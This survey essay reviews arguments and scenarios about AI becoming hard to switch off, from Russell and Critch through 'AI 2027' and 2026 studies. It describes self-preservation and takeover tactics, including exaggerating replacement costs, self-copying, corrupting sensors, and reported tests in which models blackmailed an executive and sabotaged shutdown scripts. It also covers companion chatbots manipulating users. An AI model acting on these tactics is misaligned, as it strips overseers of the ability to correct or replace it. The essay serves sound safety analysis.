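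At the end of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers how people could become dependent on machines even if engineers solved the problem of control. Until now, people have had to teach each generation the skills that keep civilisation going. If machines can do all the work, that reason for learning disappears, and people may be unable to recover what they have forgotten. Russell blames this undirected dependence on short-sighted people, not scheming machines. A well-designed machine might understand that people value their independence and refuse to do everything for them, which would work against its own entrenchment, but people could insist. Each person would save years of study by leaving a skill to the machines, while humanity would lose the ability to look after itself.

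In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell uses Forster's "The Machine Stops" to describe such a society. Everyone in the story is looked after and nobody has a useful job, so people spend their time giving and attending remote lectures, which Russell compares to online courses. He argues that scientific curiosity is not natural and took thousands of years of culture to develop, so people could lose it. He is warning about a loss of purpose and independence, a danger that would remain even if the Machine never stopped.

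### Ngo on gaining power and keeping it

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, a report published in parts in September and October 2020, sets out the case for worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. Its central argument is that people may build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and that these systems may pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones and could then take control of humanity's future. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument because humanity would become the second most powerful species on Earth.

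Ngo thinks an AI would need more than intelligence to gain control. A modern person sent back to the Stone Age would know far more than anyone there but probably could not conquer the world, because they could be in only one place at a time and would have no modern infrastructure. Ngo therefore considers two ways in which AI might gain power. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems take control of companies and institutions, or are given it by people, until the systems no longer have a reason to obey human laws. In the scenario from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a single AI makes a technological breakthrough that lets it overpower everyone else.

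Large companies already gain power while pursuing goals that many people dislike. Ngo observes that their human employees put some pressure on them to respect human values, and that this pressure would disappear if AI did the work. This helps to explain the nonviolent version of Christiano's scenario. Soldiers may refuse a government's order to do something terrible, but an automated army would remove that check and might also ignore a government trying to take back control.

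A misaligned AI with internet access could keep its power by buying or hacking enough computers to run thousands of copies of itself. People could reduce this danger by keeping AI on secure computers and allowing it only approved actions. Ngo thought competition made these precautions unlikely and expected almost everyone to have an AGI assistant on their phone instead. Any user could switch off their own assistant, but a government that wanted to switch them all off would have to take a useful service away from nearly everyone at once.

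## Why an AI might be hard to switch off: arguments and scenarios, 2021–2026

Two stories from the spring of 2021 added some detail to Christiano's 2019 essay, which did not specify the services a society would have to hand over before it could no longer take them back. Both describe an economy that AI largely runs, and no machine in either story sets out to make people need it.

### The production web

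The AI researcher Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. In its main story, software firms sell an assistant that studies a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job. The assistant spreads because companies that don't use it fall behind. Soon a group of mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities can keep going by trading with one another. Critch calls this group the "production web".

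The web sells people a wide range of cheap goods. The companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. The courts cannot help, because competition law protects consumers from being made worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

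That description mixes a barrier with dependence. In another version of Critch's story, which separates the two, some people ask their governments to shut the web down and return to an economy that humans run. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so they do nothing. Butler's Erewhonians did fight such a war and got rid of their machines, but half the population died.

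Critch tells several versions of the story. AI replaces managers before engineers in one and engineers first in another. The production web either bypasses the banks or automates them. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI would therefore achieve little, since a competitor would take its place.

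Competition explains only part of the disaster. It explains why nobody stops to correct the companies' real objectives, but the story also depends on those objectives being opaque products of training that nobody chose. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and it would have a reason to protect drinking water because its shareholders need it.

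### Machines that aim at good reports

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a similar story he had written a few months earlier, which he posted in April as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, AI designs factories, invests money and manages fleets of drones. People soon cannot judge this work directly, so they judge it by its results. Early systems cheat. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People respond sensibly by penalising any result that later proves false and adding cameras, sensors and more audits.

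This works for a long time. But machines also build the sensors, and the systems that run them have learned to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually they do this by breaking into the sensors, replacing the data with "images of optimal news forever" and stopping or killing anyone who interferes.

For part of the story, people could still switch everything off. They understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can provide good forecasts of what would happen if China kept going. Meanwhile, people are moving into beautiful new homes. Much of the difficulty of switching off comes from the disadvantage of stopping first, which an agreement between the two countries could reduce.

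People in Christiano's story rely on the machines to forecast how much they would lose by removing them, a weak point that Christiano mentions only in passing. The systems in the story forecast honestly, but a system could exaggerate the loss to stay in operation. If people expected a harm of 50 from keeping a system and would really lose only 20 by removing it, a forecast loss of 60 would be enough to save it, and people would have trouble checking the figure without attempting a shutdown.

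Christiano's machines aim for good reports, and people's reliance on them is a by-product. He also sketches a variant in which a treacherous AI would only have to make sure that people could not take back the resources it controlled, without needing to corrupt the sensors. He does not describe how it would do this.

In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives another reason people might lose track of what their machines are doing. At present, someone who puts an AI to work often has to understand the job quite well. AI may take over the step of putting AI to work too, and then nobody would need to understand the job.

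### Why people would use a dangerous system

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked why anyone would put a power-seeking AI to work. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021, concerns systems that outperform the best humans at something powerful, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith worries that people would release such a system because it did extremely well in tests.

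He imagines scientists creating chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimps don't care about people, but they will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. They would also seize power if that got them more food. When a pandemic breaks out, somebody will ask the chimps for a vaccine. Politicians who refuse their help will lose to those who accept it.

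Like Christiano's influence-seeking systems, an AI with long-term goals might make itself useful so that people want to deploy it. It could do this without intending to become hard to remove.

Carlsmith thinks people might well avert a catastrophe through what he calls "correction", which means noticing that a deployed system is seeking power and stopping it. Weak systems would probably misbehave first and give people a warning, and people do sometimes hold back from a tempting technology. Nuclear accidents led the United States to build less nuclear power, and people have refrained from cloning humans. But he does not count on warnings, because penalising lies may only teach a system to lie better, and some people would carry on even if everyone understood the danger. People have kept burning fossil fuels, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

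Carlsmith discusses dependence near the end, in a short passage on sharing power. He says that people may be unable to correct a system "or unwilling to pay the costs required to do so". For example, an AI might control weapons so powerful that fighting it would be ruinous, or it might have made so many copies of itself that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer to stop it.

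Butler's argument could explain why people keep machinery in general, but not why they would keep one particular machine. The example of the copies fills that gap. Nobody in the example needs the AI itself, but it is safe because people need their computers and cannot get rid of the AI without losing them. A machine could protect itself this way even if it provided no service.

Carlsmith put numbers on the whole argument as of April 2021. Each step assumes that the earlier ones are true, and the deadline is 2070:

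1. People can build such systems at an affordable price: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and together do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
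6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity's future could have been worth: 95%.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and varying them within limits he found reasonable gave totals from about 1% to 40%. His probability for the first step is the most outdated, because he chose it before ChatGPT existed. Treating that step as certain would raise the product from about 5% to about 8%. No step isolates dependence on AI, which could contribute to the fifth step by making people slow to act. The total is therefore a poor guide to how likely entrenchment is.

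### Why Karnofsky's AIs need a headquarters

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity even if each one were only about as capable as a person. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. He left aside the question of why AIs would turn on people.

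Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of spreading these systems through the economy, because doing so is profitable. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well and wait, like a population that avoids hopeless local uprisings until it has a real chance of winning a revolution. A few AIs cause trouble, but people don't give up AI as a result.

Karnofsky's AIs gain their numbers and access by being useful. He assumes that if their intentions became obvious, people would attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are, despite depending on the AIs. The AIs therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or appear to work hard for a company while using its computers for themselves. Later they could develop weapons that would make governments hesitate to attack.

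### Selection for systems that are hard to remove

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the clearest account of deliberate entrenchment from these years in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He applies Darwin's theory to AI, as Butler had applied it to steam engines. He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

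Hendrycks asks readers to imagine two AIs, one that is simple to deactivate and one that people have built into their daily operations. People would be much more likely to deactivate the first, so the second would spread. An AI could improve its chances of staying on by arguing that an easy off switch makes it less reliable. It could also "make operators rely on it for the operator's wellbeing, success, or basic needs". He also tells a hypothetical story in which especially savvy agents "enmesh themselves in essential functions", including power grids, financial systems and people's private lives.

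The savvy agents intend to be hard to remove, but Hendrycks's theory does not depend on them. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Accepting the argument about selection is therefore not yet a reason to believe in the savvy agents.

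The paper refers to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a system's removal cost *z*, it says that

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *w* is the number of copies a system leaves and *w̄* is the average number. The covariance, Cov, is positive when systems with a high removal cost tend to leave more copies, and Δ*z* is a copy's removal cost minus its original's. Suppose three systems with removal costs of 20, 50 and 80 leave one, two and three copies. The average removal cost rises from 50 to 60, entirely because of the first term. If developers made every copy's removal cost 10 lower than its original's, the second term would be −10 and the average would stay at 50.

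Deliberate design can therefore overcome selection, provided that developers keep up the work in every generation. Hendrycks doubts that they will, because competition rewards those who spend less on safety. But some competition has the opposite effect, since a company choosing an AI supplier has good reason to prefer one it can leave.

Hendrycks uses Internet Explorer as an example of evolution outside biology, but the case also shows how fragile dependence can be. Microsoft, then dominant in web browsers, prevented users from removing Internet Explorer from their computers, and some websites required it. People still abandoned it as other browsers improved, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022.

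### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when economies, cultures and governments stop needing people, whereas most writers on dependence focus on people's need for machines. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improved gradually and no AI plotted against anyone.

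Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot treat people too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

The economy is mostly people making things for other people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, but AI may take over those too, under the same competitive pressure as in Critch's story. People would also stop learning a skill once they expected AI to replace it, so the skill could start to disappear before any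 AI could do the work. Under the removal rule, that early loss would make the AI harder to remove once it arrived.

As wages fell, people would also lose their influence as customers. In the milder outcome, they would stay rich through investments or government payments, but more and more economic activity would serve purposes they did not choose. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they could no longer afford necessities even though the economy was booming.

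**Culture.** Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that destroyed the communities that believed in it usually disappeared with them. That limit on harmful ideas weakens if AI systems write, pass on and respond to much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out a similar personality in another company's model, although nobody had intended to preserve it. It did little harm.

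Historians have linked the spread of schooling and political rights to governments' need for taxes, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government funded by AI profits could likewise be less accountable. If its police and army were automated, it would also have less reason to fear a revolt.

The strongest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose that people lose their jobs to AI and the government taxes AI companies to support them. The payments solve the economic problem, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, which gives the state more power over them. In Forster's story, Kuno complains that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. Kulveit and colleagues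 describe how institutions could reach that point.

This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it. Companies oppose regulation to protect their future profits, states race one another, and some people defend their relationships with chatbots. Because each AI may do exactly what its operator asks, the paper concludes that aligning individual systems is not enough. It cites Christiano, Hendrycks and Critch, but its account of a society reshaped around its machines is at least as close to Weizenbaum's as to theirs.

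There is also no single switch that would stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of important ones, and taxing AI to pay for human participation. Each measure sacrifices some wealth, which creates a reason to evade it, and a country that adopted them on its own might fall behind. They say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

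One could object that people would still own the machines. The paper cites Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy also owned a great deal at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, so the example supports the milder outcome better than the worse one. The argument also assumes that AI systems follow narrow instructions without helping people foresee the consequences. An AI that served a person's wider interests might warn them and help them act with others. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would speak for people.

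### Trust as a bridge to force in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an AI that entrenches itself deliberately. A company called OpenBrain discovers that its model Agent-4 is pursuing goals of its own. In one of the two endings, the company keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 becomes an excellent assistant and a pleasant companion to company leaders and government officials, who within days would feel lost without it. It uses their trust to gain autonomy, then builds robots and factories. Once it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

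This is close to deliberate entrenchment, since Agent-5 encourages people to rely on it in order to further its own ends. But it needs their reliance only until it has its own economy and weapons, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the slow shift in who needs whom is itself the disaster. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, which it can do because it still has older models to go back to that its researchers understand better.

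### How writers in 2026 describe an indispensable AI

By 2026 some writers were describing the behaviour in enough detail that others could look for it. *Existential Indifference* (2026) imagines an AI that aims to preserve and expand human knowledge and has worked with research programmes for five years. The paper argues that such a system would tend to protect itself by "presenting itself as more indispensable than it is", by withholding information that would make it easier to replace, and by creating dependencies. The last two would make the AI harder to remove, while the first would only make it seem so, and a successful trial of a replacement would expose the exaggeration.

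The paper's remedy is an AI that places no value on its own survival, tells people about its weaknesses and supports a better successor. However, the paper allows that such an AI might still resist a shutdown it judged unjustified, because staying on would better serve its goal. Asimov's Machines reason in much the same way, and people could not easily tell whether a resistant AI cared only about knowledge or about itself. The paper tries to address this with rewards that come in separate episodes.

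*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a subtler behaviour, which it calls "shutdown avoidance". When users discuss replacing an AI system, the assistant sometimes argues against it by citing "transition risks, sunk costs, or irreplaceable capabilities". Sunk costs don't make a system harder to replace, but transition risks do, and an honest adviser would mention them too. To distinguish shutdown avoidance from honest advice, an observer would need to know whether the assistant raises the same risks when users discuss replacing a system other than itself.

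*Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post about how power could become locked in, describes a treacherous turn in which an AI, once it has enough autonomy, acts to "entrench its position". The AI could do this with weapons or copies of itself as well as with services.

Sienicki and Sienicki define entrenchment by whether people could still take back a task in practice, with the knowledge, money and organisation they have left. Their definition assumes no motive and would cover Butler's steam engines as well as Agent-5. This makes it useful for measuring entrenchment, but it can't show who caused it.

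### What tests of real models have found

Tests have produced good evidence that models sometimes resist shutdown, but little evidence about whether they would make people dependent on them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which models tried to avoid shutdown, used deception or pressure and, in a few cases, attempted to copy themselves to another machine. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model handling a fictional company's e-mail threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him replacing it. In Palisade's, models sabotaged a shutdown script to continue solving mathematics problems. The review stresses that none of this means the models want to survive. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites work that attributes the behaviour to the needs of the task, much as Omohundro did with the chess robot. In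 these tests, a model responds to an immediate threat with force, blackmail or escape, so they do not show whether it would entrench itself through months or years of helpful work. Researchers could test for entrenchment by asking a model to write instructions for its replacement and checking whether they were worse than those it wrote for a different system. The shutdown avoidance in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* does not supply the missing evidence, because the researchers appear to have planted it to test whether they could detect it.

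The most direct evidence of AI encouraging people to rely on it comes from companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users reported that their companions often expressed needs of their own and made them feel responsible for the companion's wellbeing. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Users said that such pleas worked, and that companions also encouraged them to put the relationship first. This makes the companions harder to give up, because leaving feels like hurting someone. The interviews cannot show why the chatbots behave this way. They may be imitating needy lovers in their training data, or their makers may have rewarded behavior that kept customers talking.

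### Would slow adoption keep people in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of these scenarios. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. People would have time to learn from failures, and much human work would be supervising AI. They point out that engineers already have many ways to control systems they don't fully understand, including audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

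Critics answer that people are often less careful than this. In July 2025, after an update, the social network X's built-in chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it for facts. The episode is evidence against the idea that public failure makes people cautious. It is weaker evidence about hospitals and power stations, where mistakes have worse consequences than embarrassment and regulators can influence decisions.

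If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, "AI 2027" is wrong, and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI workers would take much longer to deploy. Slow adoption is a weaker answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because dependence can also grow slowly. The banks that Weizenbaum described came to depend on computers over decades, and Joy was alarmed to hear that people would get used to each change. A slow process gives people more time to maintain their skills and backups, but they may also forget why they need them. The outcome depends on whether somebody pays for the backups during the years when nothing goes wrong.

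### Does the AI need a motive?

People come to depend on almost anything useful, so an AI may become hard to do without simply because it is good at its job. *Un-unpluggability: Can't we just unplug it?* supports this view. It lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: it gains power quickly, it hides its power or its aims, it has backups, people depend on it, it defends itself, or it spreads. It argues that a system would itself benefit from hiding, fighting back and spreading, while its developers might have mixed feelings about these properties. But developers competing for customers also want people to depend on their systems. According to the essay, this dependence will probably cause trouble before most of the other properties do, through emotional attachment as much as economic need.

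Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe societies that cannot reverse their dependence on AI, and neither account requires an AI that wants to be kept. This is a strong objection to treating dependence as a sign of scheming. Such a motive would be visible only when people tried to become less dependent. If a hospital trained its staff to work without its AI, a system that was merely useful would help with the training or ignore it, while a self-protecting one would find reasons to delay the training or would do it badly.

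An AI could also benefit from dependence it did not create. A reader of *Can't we just unplug it?* suggested that people will first come to rely on many narrow systems, both economically and emotionally, and that a more general AI will then emerge within one of them and inherit its position. By then, the reader thought, nobody would pull the plug even if everyone agreed that the systems had a 1% chance of leading to human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Under the removal rule, people acting together would accept that risk only if switching the systems off would do harm on a similar scale.
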